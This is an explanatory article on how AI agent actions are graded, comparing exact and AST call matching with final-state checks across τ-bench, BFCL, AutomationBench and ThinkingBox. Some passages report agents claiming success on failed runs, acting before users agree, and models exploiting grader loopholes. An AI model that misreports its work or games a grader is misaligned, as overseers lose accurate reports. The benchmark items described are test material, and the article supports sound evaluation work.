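# Exact-match and state-based evaluation of AI agent actions: brittleness, reproducibility and simulator fidelity

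## Agent actions, graders and simulators: the basic terms

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks by acting on other software. It may look up records, edit files, send messages or cancel orders. It does this through tools, which are functions a developer has described to the model, and each use of a tool is a tool call. Because a test suite can involve thousands of runs, code usually checks whether the agent acted correctly. The code can compare the agent's calls with a list the test's author wrote beforehand, or it can let the calls run in an imitation of the real system and then inspect the records they leave. The two methods agree on many runs but not all, and their disagreements affect how far anyone can trust an agent's score.

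### Tools and tool calls

A language model on its own produces only text. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes how that text becomes an action. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and definitions of the tools it may use. Each definition contains a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the parameters and their types. The model replies with a tool call, and the application runs the matching code and sends back the result. The model then either answers the user or makes another call.

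The call itself is short. This one, written in the data format JSON, changes the delivery address on an order in an online shop:

```json
{
  "name": "update_address",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": 17,
    "address": "9 Elm Road"
  }
}
```

Systems wrap this pair of fields differently. OpenAI adds an identifier so that the application can match each result to its call. The Model Context Protocol (2025), an open standard through which servers offer tools to language models, puts the name and arguments inside a larger request. Under this protocol, a call that fails because of a wrongly formatted date or a broken business rule returns an error message that the model can use to correct the call. A good run may therefore contain a failed call followed by a successful one, so a grader needs a rule for scoring such runs.

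A trace is the ordered record of an agent's calls, their results and the agent's messages in one run. Some authors prefer "transcript" or "trajectory".

### The parts of a test

A test of an agent has a request, a starting state, a set of tools, a reference solution and a grader. The state is everything the system stores that later calls or checks could depend on, such as database records and files. The reference solution, which many papers call the "gold" sequence, is the series of calls that the test's author wrote as a correct way to do the task. The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether a run passed.

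*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) combines these parts in a form that later work has often borrowed. Its simulated shop holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent gets 15 tools and a written policy. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but would settle for whichever saves more money. The reference is a single call that returns the bottle and refunds a named payment card. A language model plays the customer from an instruction, and the agent sees neither the instruction nor the reference. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities, and rewrote each instruction until they believed only one final database state could be right.

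A smaller shop will serve as the running example here. A customer asks the assistant to send order 17 to 9 Elm Road and to cancel order 18, which she placed by mistake. Both orders are still pending. The reference solution has five calls:

1. `get_user("u204")`
2. `get_order(17)`
3. `get_order(18)`
4. `update_address(17, "9 Elm Road")`
5. `cancel_order(18, "ordered by mistake")`

The shop's policy says that the assistant must read the changes back to the customer and wait for her to agree before making them.

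### Notation, and the two ways of grading

Write s₀ for the starting state and a₁ to aₙ for the agent's calls, in order. The transition T(s, a) is the state that results when call a runs in state s, so that

sᵢ = T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), for i = 1 to n,

and sₙ is the final state. Each call also returns a result to the agent. In τ-bench T is an ordinary Python function, and the same call in the same state always has the same effect. That need not hold elsewhere: Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define the transition as a probability distribution over next states. Nor is the agent always the only one acting. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, give the simulated customer tools as well, so that a customer with a faulty phone can switch off its airplane mode when the agent suggests it.

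Read-only calls don't change the state, so s₀ to s₃ in the example are the same state. In s₄, order 17 has the new address. In s₅, order 18 is also marked as cancelled, with the reason stored with it.

Let r₁ to rₘ be the reference calls and s* the state they lead to from s₀. An exact matcher grades the sequence of calls. Its strict form passes a run only if n = m and aᵢ = rᵢ for every i. Some looser forms ignore the order. Others parse each call and accept any of several listed values for an argument (AST match). Barres and colleagues offer an even looser option, which requires only that every reference call appear somewhere in the trace.

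A state check grades sₙ. It may require sₙ to equal s*, which *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls final-state evaluation. It may instead test sₙ against a list of conditions, as Barres and colleagues do in their telephone-support tasks. One of their conditions is that the customer's service is connected.

The table shows how a strict exact matcher and a state check that requires sₙ = s* grade six possible runs of the shop example. The last column gives the verdict a person who knows the shop's policy would probably reach.

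| What the agent did | Exact match | State check | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the five reference calls in order, after the customer agreed | pass | pass | correct |
| Looked up order 18 before order 17, otherwise the same | fail | pass | correct |
| Left out `get_user`, otherwise the same | fail | pass | depends on whether the shop requires the lookup |
| Gave the reason as "placed in error" | fail | fail | correct |
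| Changed the address to 9 Elm Street | fail | fail | incorrect |
| Made the five reference calls without waiting for the customer to agree | pass | pass | incorrect |

The run with the differently worded reason ends in a state sₙ that differs from s*, because the simulated shop stores the reason as free text. The run would still pass a list of conditions that covered only the address and the status of each order. Several other sequences of the same five calls, with the lookups rearranged, would also complete the task.

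### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a correct run that the grader fails, and a false positive is an incorrect run that it passes. Programmers often use the terms the other way round, with an alarm as the "positive". The exact matcher produces a false negative when the agent looks up order 18 first. Both methods produce a false negative when the agent rewords the reason, and a false positive when it acts without the customer's agreement. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their benchmark can breach the policy by issuing a return without asking for confirmation and still score full marks.

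The two kinds of error can hide each other in an average. Let p be the true share of correct runs, f the share of correct runs that the grader fails, and g the share of incorrect runs that it passes. The reported pass rate is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

With p = 0.60, f = 0.10 and g = 0.15, this comes to 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60. The score is exactly right, but 12 of every 100 verdicts are wrong. Comparing a benchmark's average with the average an expert would give therefore provides only weak evidence about the grader, so someone has to compare the verdicts run by run.

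Here, the standard for that comparison is expert judgment. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey on judging test results, Barr, Harman and colleagues imagine a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, but concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. In their terms, a grader is sound if every run it accepts is correct (no false positives) and complete if it accepts every correct run (no false negatives). In general, no grader is both. Experts are a practical substitute for the ground truth, but they can disagree, as they might over the missing `get_user` call. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* addresses this through task design, defining a good task as one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict.

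### Simulators

A destructive call is one whose effect reaches other people or cannot be undone. `cancel_order` is destructive, as are calls that delete, send or pay. Few shops would let an untested agent make such calls on real orders. Li and colleagues give cost, safety and privacy among the reasons for not letting models practise on real systems, and add that these systems never return to quite the same state for a second attempt. Tests therefore use a simulator, which is software or a language model that stands in for the real tools, services or users. In τ-bench, Python functions simulate the shop and a language model simulates the customer.

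A state check needs a simulator or a real system, because otherwise there is no sₙ to inspect. An exact matcher can grade a single call as plain text. But in a task of several steps, the agent needs the result of `get_order(18)` before it can sensibly cancel anything, so something has to supply that result however the run is graded. A simulator also allows replay, which means running the recorded calls again from a fresh copy of s₀ to recompute the state or the score. All of this depends on the simulator's fidelity, which is how closely its responses and state changes match those of the real target in the respects that matter to the test.

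### Behaviour and state in software testing

Programmers drew the same distinction well before there were language-model agents. Martin Fowler's *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007), an essay first published in 2004, uses the example of an order for 50 bottles that a program must fill from a warehouse. In state verification, the test runs the order against a working warehouse object, then checks that the order is marked as filled and that the remaining stock is zero. In behaviour verification, the test replaces the warehouse with a mock, an object programmed in advance with the calls it should receive, and checks that the order called the mock once to check the stock and then again to remove it. Fowler prefers state verification, because tests of calls tend to break when a programmer reorganises code that still works. He makes an exception for things like a cache, a store of recent answers kept for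 speed, because its state does not show whether a lookup found its answer there. The parallel with agents is close but imperfect, because a programmer can read the code and know which calls it will make, whereas an agent may choose a different route on every run.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, a grader is usually called a "test oracle". Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into the input, the program, its output and the oracle, and observe that the oracle is the part that is hard to obtain. In their example, a function that checks whether a year is a leap year returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the tester must already know that 1900 was not a leap year, and for most real programs nobody has the right answers ready. Barr and colleagues define the oracle problem as this difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour.

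With agents, much of the difficulty shifts to getting the reference solution right. Mughal and Bilal distinguish the source of a verdict's authority, meaning what one would cite to defend it, from the mechanism that computes it. In these terms, an exact matcher and a comparison with s* are different mechanisms with the same source, the reference solution. If the reference in the shop test misspelled the address as "9 Elm Raod", both would fail every agent that got the address right.

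Another difficulty is that the code that decides pass or fail can have bugs like any other software, and its makers seldom test it. People sometimes mean this by "the oracle problem" in agent testing. Chen (2026) says in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that every test run uses this code, the oracle, without testing it. Benchmark builders tend to treat the grader as the definition of success, so they have no separate standard for finding errors in it.

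In Chen's own case, τ-bench's grader worked out the expected final state by resetting the database and running the reference calls in it, but it never restored the agent's state. The benchmark's own runner was unaffected because it recorded the agent's state before the reset. Chen's separate scoring program read the database again after each session, so it got the reference state instead of the agent's. Of 4,320 runs, 4,194 passed the database check, but only 2,883 passed when Chen replayed the recorded calls on a clean database. Overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first. The defect was not visible in a table of scores, though other users had already reported the side effect publicly.

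Graders can also reject correct answers. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after repairs to the benchmark and with a less restrictive program around the model. Anthropic does not report how much of the gain came from fixing the grader.

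Some checks on a grader take little effort. The reference solution should pass, which also proves that the task is solvable, and a run in which the agent does nothing should fail. Barres and colleagues run a similar check on their generated tasks, confirming that each one stays unsolved until every reference call has run. Chen went further and planted faults in graders, using 21 broken versions across three test domains. A suite of eight checks caught 54 of the 57 combinations whose behaviour measurably differed from the original's. All three misses involved the same fault, a grader that suppressed its own error messages. Because Chen wrote the faults, this result is weak evidence that the checks would catch faults nobody has thought of. Such trials are still uncommon. In the 83 studies of oracles involving language models that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, researchers most often judged an oracle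 by its resemblance to a known one rather than by whether it caught planted faults.

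## The case for checking the calls themselves

A state check relies on a simulator, the code that resets it and the final comparison, and a fault in any of them can change the score. Chen's bug, for example, was in the reset. Call matching needs far less code because it can grade the calls without running them.

The best-known version is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test and ranking of language models from the University of California, Berkeley. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) say that tool use is hard to test in a standard way because it is difficult to decide when a call is valid and to collect realistic functions. They use AST match to check validity, and say that it scales easily to thousands of functions. BFCL has since added longer conversations, which it grades by state and response, but it still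 uses AST match for single requests. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, an announcement written with members of the Berkeley team, describes the method as "still the gold standard for zero-shot calls", meaning calls a model makes without seeing worked examples.

Other researchers have adopted AST match. *Tool-R0* (2026), on agents that learn to use tools without training data, applies it to all five tool-calling benchmarks the paper describes. *MCPToolBench++* (2025) applies it to tools that servers offer through the Model Context Protocol.

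### BFCL's AST match, step by step

An abstract syntax tree (AST) is the structure a compiler builds from the text of a program. For a tool call, the tree has the function's name at the top and a branch for each argument.

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, the documentation for a simplified version of the benchmark, prints one test item in full. A user has been playing a game in which a die lands on six 60% of the time, and wants to know the odds of getting exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one function, `calc_binomial_probability`, with three required parameters: the number of trials n (an integer), the number of successes k (an integer) and the probability of success p (a decimal number). The reference is

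`calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`

BFCL grades this item by running the function, but the item is simple enough to show how an AST match works. Suppose the model answers `calc_binomial_probability(p=0.6, n=20, k=5)`.

1. The checker parses the text into a tree. Spacing drops out, and so does the order of named arguments, so it doesn't matter that p came first.
2. It compares the function's name with the name in the reference.
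3. It looks for the required parameters. According to Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, BFCL's checker treats every parameter in the reference as required, even one whose default would have given the same value.
4. It compares types. Here 20 and 5 are integers and 0.6 is a decimal. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes stricter rules for some types: a true-or-false value must match directly, and a list must match item by item, in order.
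5. It looks up each value in a list of acceptable answers for that parameter. Each list in this example has one entry, but for a city the author might accept both "New York" and "NYC".

The call passes. If the model instead misreads "five sixes" and answers with k=6, the name, the parameters and the types are all right, but the call fails at the last step because 6 is not on the list for k. The checker can report exactly which argument was wrong. Running the function would return about 0.49% instead of the correct 0.13%, which shows that there is an error but doesn't identify the argument that caused it.

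Comparisons of text values need some tolerance, because a model may write "new york" for "New York". *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer that strips punctuation and converts everything to lower case before comparing. This prevents some false negatives but introduces a few false positives. For example, the scorer would match `report-1.pdf` with `report_1.pdf`, even though a file system would treat them as different files.

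Some requests need several calls. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains BFCL's four basic categories. "Simple" tasks need one call. "Multiple" tasks also need one call, but the model has to choose among several functions. "Parallel" tasks need several independent calls to one function, and "parallel-multiple" tasks need several calls and a choice among functions. Patel and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the circumference of a circle and the area of a square. Neither call depends on the other, so the checker ignores their order. It gives no partial credit, so a model that gets the circle right and the square wrong fails the item.

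### From one call to a whole trace

The same comparison extends to a trace. The notation a ~ r means that call a passes the steps above when compared with reference call r. As before, the agent makes n calls and the reference has m. The table defines four common modes and gives their results for two harmless variations on the shop example.

| Mode | A run passes if | Order 18 looked up before order 17 | One extra `get_order(17)` |
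|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | n = m, and aᵢ ~ rᵢ for every i | fail | fail |
| In-order | the trace contains calls matching r₁, r₂, …, rₘ in that order, with any others between them | fail | pass |
| Any-order | n = m, and the two lists pair off one to one so that every pair matches | pass | fail |
| Subset | every reference call pairs with a different matching call somewhere in the trace | pass | pass |

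BFCL's rule for parallel calls is the any-order mode. The exact mode is the strictest, since any run that passes it also passes the other three. In-order matching allows extra calls and any-order matching allows reordering, so passing one doesn't imply passing the other. A run that passes both must also pass the exact mode, because it contains the whole reference in order and has no extra calls.

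The looser modes are unsafe for some tools. If the agent made all five reference calls and then cancelled order 17, the in-order and subset modes would still pass the run. An author who wants to allow extra lookups but not extra cancellations has to treat the two kinds of tool differently.

Developers can use these modes (exact, in-order and any-order) in a Python toolkit documented in Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*. Exact mode gives 1 or 0, while the other two can also give scores in between. For in-order matching, the software finds the longest series of tool names that appears in the same order in the expected and actual calls. It divides the length of that series by the number of calls the agent made to get precision, and by the number expected to get recall. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, or F1. If the expected calls are a, b, c and the agent makes a, x, b, the longest series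 is a, b, and the score is 2/3.

In the shop example, the run with the extra cancellation has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.91. A run with one harmless extra lookup gets the same score. The comparison covers only the names of tools, so a run that cancels order 17 instead of order 18 scores a perfect 1. Pydantic provides a separate check for arguments that would catch that mistake, but a developer who used only the trace score would miss it.

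IBM's *Overview* of the evaluation framework for its agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate, sets a stricter standard. A run succeeds only if the agent makes all the required calls in the correct order, with the expected inputs, and then gives the user a good summary. In IBM's example, an employee asks about her time off in January 2025, and the agent must look up her assignment number before it can request the schedule. The reference records these dependencies as a graph, which can leave the order of independent steps open. *MCPToolBench++* uses a similar graph for tasks like drawing a chart from the results of four earlier calls.

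IBM also lets the author choose how strictly to compare each argument. The default is an exact match. An "optional" argument may be missing but must be right if present, and the grader disregards an "ignore" argument. A "fuzzy" argument needs only a similar meaning. In the shop, an author could mark the cancellation reason as fuzzy, and "placed in error" would probably pass. But IBM's fuzzy matching first uses a language model to check whether the two texts mean the same, so the verdict on that argument may vary between runs. Marking the reason as "ignore" would keep the grader deterministic, but then any reason would pass.

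### What matching offers

A matcher doesn't use a simulator, so simulator errors can't affect its verdicts. Patel and colleagues replaced each BFCL function with a stub that records its arguments and returns them, so no call reached an outside service. The verdict depended only on the model's output, the function definitions and the reference.

For many tools, checking the calls themselves is the only realistic option. Agarwal and colleagues were building a router, a small model that sends each request to the cheapest language model likely to get its tool calls right. To train and test it, they ran about 97,000 queries through eight models, producing nearly 780,000 outputs to grade. The queries involved thousands of functions, many of them other companies' private services. The researchers judged it infeasible to run the calls, so they compared ASTs using their own modified checker. They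 ran calls only for BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which come with simulators.

In tasks with several steps, something still has to supply the results of earlier calls. Agarwal and colleagues cut long conversations into separate turns. The model sees the recorded conversation so far, including the results of earlier calls, and supplies the next calls, so it never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes. Patel and colleagues tested chains of 2 to 20 calls in which models wrote all the calls in one script and worked out the intermediate values themselves. This works for values a model can calculate, such as an area or a sum, but not for values it has to look up, such as whether an order has already shipped.

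Matching is also cheap. Pydantic describes its checks as cheap enough to run on every case in every experiment. Berkeley's BFCL software collects models' responses with one command and grades the stored responses with another, so someone who finds a mistake in a reference call can correct it and regrade every model without paying for new responses.

Checking the calls is also deterministic, so the same calls always get the same verdict. This matters most in experiments that compare two versions of something, because the grader adds no noise. *Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested whether models could read tool descriptions in more compact formats than JSON. On part of BFCL, the accuracy of Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% with JSON to 53% with a format called TOON. Inconsistent grading cannot explain that drop, as it might if a language model were the judge. Patel and colleagues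 cite an audit that found 20% misalignment between human graders and the model judge in one of BFCL's modes, and they avoided that mode in their own tests.

An agent can still behave differently from run to run even when the grader is deterministic. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated an earlier version of their tests 20 times, between 10% and 22% of each model's outcomes changed at least once.

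Matching calls also helps identify the mistake behind a failure. In an example that Agarwal and colleagues take from BFCL, a user asks an agent to buy 150 shares at the current price. The agent might order 1,500 shares, sell instead of buying, or skip the price lookup and make up a number. All three errors leave the wrong order in the account, but comparing the calls shows directly which argument was wrong or which call was missing. Pydantic's check on the set of tools likewise lists missing and unexpected tools.

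This kind of detail helped Patel and colleagues find two causes of failure that a pass rate alone would have hidden. Their main question was whether models do better when they write tool calls as Python code instead of JSON. Three older OpenAI models did worse with Python, by 19.7 to 26.9 percentage points, because they wrote the two characters `\n` where a line break belonged, which crashed the scripts. In another test, which asked for many calls in a single step, Claude Sonnet 5 began dropping JSON calls once the number passed about 70.

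Finally, a matcher can grade actions that nobody would want a test to carry out, such as deleting an account or transferring money, because the test can use a stub that only records the call and has no connection to a real system. A good simulator also allows this, but someone has to build it and make sure it isn't connected to the real system by mistake.

### Matching compared with running the calls

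Patil and colleagues defend AST match mainly on practical grounds. Their lay summary describes checking the structure of each call "rather than running every tool for real", which lets the benchmark grow to thousands of functions. This leaves open how often the verdict would change if the calls were run.

Early versions of BFCL offer some evidence, because they scored some tasks by AST and others by execution. *APIGen* (2024) describes the execution test as going a step further by running the call to verify that it works. The two scores can differ a lot, in either direction. In *ChatGLM* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 59% on the AST tasks and 70% on the execution tasks. In *Hephaestus* (2025), a model with extra training on agent tasks scored 15.4% on AST and 2.2% on execution. *ChatGLM* also reports that execution scores rose smoothly with model size, while overall accuracy did not.

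The two groups contain different tasks, so these gaps shouldn't be read as error rates for AST match. The AST group includes Java and JavaScript, for example, and the execution group includes calls to web services. A model might score lower on one group because its tasks are harder. Measuring how often the methods disagree requires grading the same calls both ways.

### What the author has to know in advance

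Matching relies on the test's author to list every acceptable call. The author could miss one even in the die example, which seems to have only one right answer. A model could count the rolls that are not sixes and answer `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)`. Five sixes in 20 rolls means 15 other results, each with a probability of 0.4, so the function returns the same 0.13%. A grader that compared the results would accept this call, but an AST match would reject it unless the author had listed it.

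The shop example allows more variation. If the agent does all three lookups before making either change, there are 3! × 2! = 12 possible orders for the five calls. An any-order match or a dependency map accepts all 12. Neither helps with the cancellation reason, which a model could word in many ways. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) puts placeholders in the reference where a text has no single right answer or a value depends on an earlier call. *MCPToolBench++* notes that different models tend to take different paths through the same task, so a list of calls based on one model's habits may not suit another.

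An odd result in Patel and colleagues' scores may be related. On their 309 BFCL items, with ordinary JSON calls, GPT-4o from November 2024 got 81.9%. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the newest models in the test, got 72.2%, but 82.8% when it wrote its calls as code. The newer model may really be worse at JSON calls, or it may more often make reasonable calls that are missing from the list of accepted answers. The scores alone don't show which, and Patel and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from any single model's result. But Agarwal and colleagues' more lenient checker accepted 67 of 2,351 single-turn answers that BFCL's had rejected.

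The assumption is safest when whoever writes the test decides what is acceptable, as in regression testing, where developers check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Call matching is most useful here. Developers record a run they are happy with and use its calls as the reference. After each change to the prompt, the model or the tools, they check whether the agent still makes the same calls. A mismatch means only that the behaviour has changed, and a developer can look at the trace and decide whether the new path is also fine. If it is, they update the reference, having lost a few minutes to the false alarm.

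Some procedures also have a fixed path for good reason. In one of Pydantic's examples, an agent must validate a shipment before submitting it. The shop might likewise require a `get_user` call before any change, as an identity check. A run that skipped this call would then be wrong even if both orders ended up as the customer wanted, and only checking the calls would catch the error.

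## The case for checking the state the agent leaves behind

A state check tests whether the agent produced the result the user asked for. When a customer asks a shop to cancel an order, she usually doesn't care which records the assistant looked up first, and a message saying the order is cancelled doesn't help her if it isn't.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) applies this view without exceptions. The benchmark, built at the automation company Zapier, simulates 47 business applications, such as email, calendars and sales databases, and grades only the data in them when the agent stops. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event. The agent has to find the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the losing meeting as rescheduled and post a summary in a Slack channel. Any method is allowed, and an agent that updates a record five times scores the same as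 one that updates it once, although the leaderboard also shows what each run cost.

Nobody could list every acceptable trace for tasks like these. Opus made an average of 29.8 calls per task, Gemini 35.4 and GPT-5.4 43.9. Even short tasks allow several routes. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. A strict test might require the agent to fetch the booking, fetch the guest's profile, change the booking and update the support ticket, in that order. It would reject an agent that read the ticket first, skipped the unnecessary profile lookup or repeated a lookup after a temporary error, though each of these could complete the task.

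The quiet-room example also shows why the agent's own account is poor evidence. The agent tells the guest that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes ThinkingBox as grading agents "on the records they leave behind, not the sentences they generate". Shepard and Salimans found that the agent declared success in 72% of Opus's failed runs, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's. This is a strong argument against graders that read only the final message, but a weaker one against call matching, which would also detect that the agent never made the update.

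State checks differ in how much of the state they compare and when. The main designs compare the whole final state, compare the state after every turn of the conversation, or check a list of conditions written for each task.

### Whole-state comparison in τ-bench and τ²-bench

τ-bench requires the agent's final database to be identical to the one that the reference solution produces. The grader works as follows.

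1. It computes a hash of the agent's final database. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data: identical databases have the same hash, and different ones almost never do.
2. It loads a fresh copy of s₀ and runs the reference calls r₁ to rₘ in it, which produces s*.
3. It hashes s* and compares the two fingerprints.
4. If the customer needed some information, it searches the agent's messages for the required text.

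With h for the hash, the score is

R = D × O,

where D is 1 if h(sₙ) = h(s*) and 0 otherwise, and O is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required item and 0 otherwise. Because the two are multiplied, there is no partial credit.

In the shop example, s* is the database with the new address on order 17 and order 18 cancelled with the reason "ordered by mistake". The customer asked for no information, so O is 1 and the score depends on the database alone. If she had also asked for the refund amount, the author would have added it to the required items. An agent that made both changes but never told her the amount would then score 0.

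The great advantage of comparing everything is that the test author doesn't have to foresee what might go wrong. If the agent also cancels order 19 or changes a stranger's address, the hashes differ and the run fails. But the same strictness also fails the run with the reworded reason. The method also depends on replaying the reference correctly, which is where Chen's bug arose.

Barres and colleagues made the rule more flexible in τ²-bench. Each task names the checks that count towards its score. These may include the database comparison, conditions on the environment, required calls and information for the user. If B is the set of checks a task names, and Cₖ is 1 when check k passes and 0 when it fails, then

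R = ∏ Cₖ, over every k in B.

τ-bench's rule is the case in which B contains the database comparison and the check on the agent's answer. Keren and colleagues note that most tasks leave checks on calls and communication out of the main reward, and they use the final state alone in their own extension of the benchmark.

Two scores under the same benchmark's name may therefore follow different scoring rules, so anyone comparing them needs to know the release as well as the name. An adaptation by Inspect Evals from early 2026 counts a telephone-support task as passed only if the agent makes all the required calls correctly and the final state also matches. GPT-5 scored 93.9% on it, against 95.8% on the benchmark's own leaderboard. That gap is smaller than the standard error of 2.3 points, so it is no evidence that the rule made a difference. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, changed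 the scoring again in version 1.0.0, which it launched as τ³-bench in March 2026.

### Comparison after every turn in BFCL

BFCL's longer conversations use simulators of eight services, including a file system, a messaging service and a trading account. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes the checker's exact rule, based on a reading of its code. Each test has all of the user's messages scripted in advance and reference calls written for each turn. The checker runs the agent's calls in one copy of the services and the reference calls in another, then compares the two copies at the end of each turn.

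Let xₖ be the state of the agent's copy after turn k, and x*ₖ the state of the reference copy. Let Yₖ be all the results that the agent's calls have returned so far, and Y*ₖ the results of the reference calls in turn k. Turn k passes if

pub(xₖ) = pub(x*ₖ) and Y*ₖ ⊆ Yₖ,

where pub(x) is the public part of the state. If the reference calls return the same result twice, the agent must have received it twice as well. The conversation passes if every turn does.

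The public part leaves out any attribute whose name begins with an underscore, which is how Python programmers mark data for internal use. The file system's current folder is one such attribute, so an agent that moves to the wrong folder can still pass unless a later call exposes the mistake.

The condition on results is needed because many calls only read data. In the benchmark's basic category, 532 of the 1,142 reference calls are reads. Comparing states alone would pass an agent that skipped a lookup, or did nothing in a turn that needed only lookups. The condition on results requires the agent to obtain the same information as the reference, in any order. The code contains a check on the order of calls, but it is switched off.

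Suppose the author splits the shop example into two turns. In turn 1, the customer makes her request and the reference does the three lookups. In turn 2, she agrees to the changes, and the reference updates the address and cancels the order. Under this rule, an agent that looks up order 18 before order 17 passes. An agent that leaves out `get_user` fails because the customer's record is missing from Y₁, though it would pass under τ-bench's rule.

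An agent that changes the orders without waiting for the customer to agree also fails, because its state at the end of turn 1 already differs from the reference's. A comparison made only at the end of the conversation would miss this. Checking after every turn can therefore enforce a rule about when to act, if the test's author gives the customer's agreement its own turn. BFCL doesn't use the check this way. Kovalenko and Redchych found that 322 of the 734 reference turns in the basic category contain a destructive call, with no confirmation before any of them.

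### Conditions written for each task

A list of conditions lets the author decide which parts of the state matter. AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated applications, grades the final database this way. Kovalenko and Redchych describe its grader as a set of unit tests (small programs that each check one thing) which also catch changes that nobody asked for. With q conditions, each worth 1 or 0, the score is

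R = c₁(s₀, sₙ) × c₂(s₀, sₙ) × … × c_q(s₀, sₙ).

The starting state appears in the formula because a test for unintended changes has to compare the state before and after the run. Let Δ(s₀, sₙ) be the set of fields that differ between the two. The shop example needs three conditions:

- c₁: the address on order 17 is 9 Elm Road.
- c₂: order 18 is cancelled.
- c₃: Δ(s₀, sₙ) contains nothing except the address on order 17 and the status and cancellation reason of order 18.

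The run with the differently worded reason now passes, because no condition checks the reason. Without the last condition, an agent that completed the task and then cancelled order 19 would pass too. Whole-state comparison catches such extra changes automatically.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) bases its grading on Δ, with a "state-diff contract" for each of 224 tasks in scheduling, messaging, file management and project management. AutomationBench also uses conditions, some of them negative, so that an agent can't pass by emailing everyone in the company to reach the right recipient. Shepard and Salimans found some of the loopholes in their grader by training models on the benchmark and watching for shortcuts, then tightened the checks.

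Microsoft's account of ThinkingBox describes both kinds of check for the quiet-room task. One tests whether the booking contains the request, the support ticket is solved, and the ticket records a completed modification. It would also pass an agent that did the task correctly and then refunded another guest. The other compares a hash of the whole database with the expected hash, so the refund would make the run fail. This version also uses a language model to judge whether the agent said that the preference was subject to availability, which the database can't show and an agent could phrase in many ways.

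The table shows how the three designs apply to the shop example if the customer's agreement has its own turn under BFCL's rule and the list of conditions is c₁ to c₃.

| What the agent did | τ-bench's rule | BFCL's rule | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the five reference calls in order, after the customer agreed | pass | pass | pass |
| Looked up order 18 before order 17 | pass | pass | pass |
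| Left out `get_user` | pass | fail | pass |
| Gave the reason as "placed in error" | fail | fail | pass |
| Changed the address to 9 Elm Street | fail | fail | fail |
| Made both changes before the customer agreed | pass | fail | pass |
| Did the task, then also cancelled order 19 | fail | fail | fail |
| Changed nothing and told the customer it was done | fail | fail | fail |

### What the test's author has to supply

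All three designs need a simulator whose state the grader can read, which is the main requirement that call matching avoids. Their other requirements differ.

For whole-state comparison, the task author writes a reference solution and the software runs it to derive the target state s*. This makes the method easy to automate. Keren and colleagues produced 278 tasks by first generating plausible sequences of tools, then having a language model write a customer's request and database records to fit each one. Creating tasks by hand is slow because the author has to write the instructions, set up the records, find the right calls and confirm that the target state is consistent and reachable. Mistakes are also common. Keren and colleagues cite an audit that identified dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench.

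The method also needs tasks with only one right outcome. "Book me any free slot on Tuesday" has no single s*. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the research paper on ThinkingBox, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) therefore exclude requests with several defensible resolutions.

BFCL's rule requires a reference for every turn, and the author must be able to write the user's messages before knowing what the agent will say. The simulator's programmer also influences the grading, perhaps without realising it, by choosing which attributes to make private.

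With task-specific conditions, the task author doesn't need a reference solution to grade a run and can accept, for example, any free slot on Tuesday. But for each task, the author has to think of every requirement and decide which side effects are harmless. A forgotten condition produces false positives, and one that is too narrow produces false negatives.

Conditions also limit which tasks a benchmark can include. AutomationBench uses only exact text matches and structural checks, so every task must end in a definite change to some record. If a task calls for judgment, such as rating a sales lead, the agent must enter its decision in a field. The benchmark can check whether an agent sent an email with the required details to the right person, but not whether the email was well written.

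When a task has no reference solution to run, its author needs some other proof that it is solvable. Shepard and Salimans gave models hints that named the operations to use but not the values to enter, and even small models then scored around 80% to 100%. Without hints, the best model in April 2026, Opus 4.7, scored only 9.9%, which might otherwise suggest that most of the tasks were broken. Keren and colleagues run a similar test on their generated tasks, giving an agent the reference calls in shuffled order with some of the arguments hidden.

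### ThinkingBox and repeated runs

ThinkingBox is a large, recent example of whole-state comparison. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in five fictional organisations: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. A language model plays the customer or employee and reveals details only when the agent asks for them. Each attempt starts with new copies of the tools and the same initial records, so one run cannot affect another.

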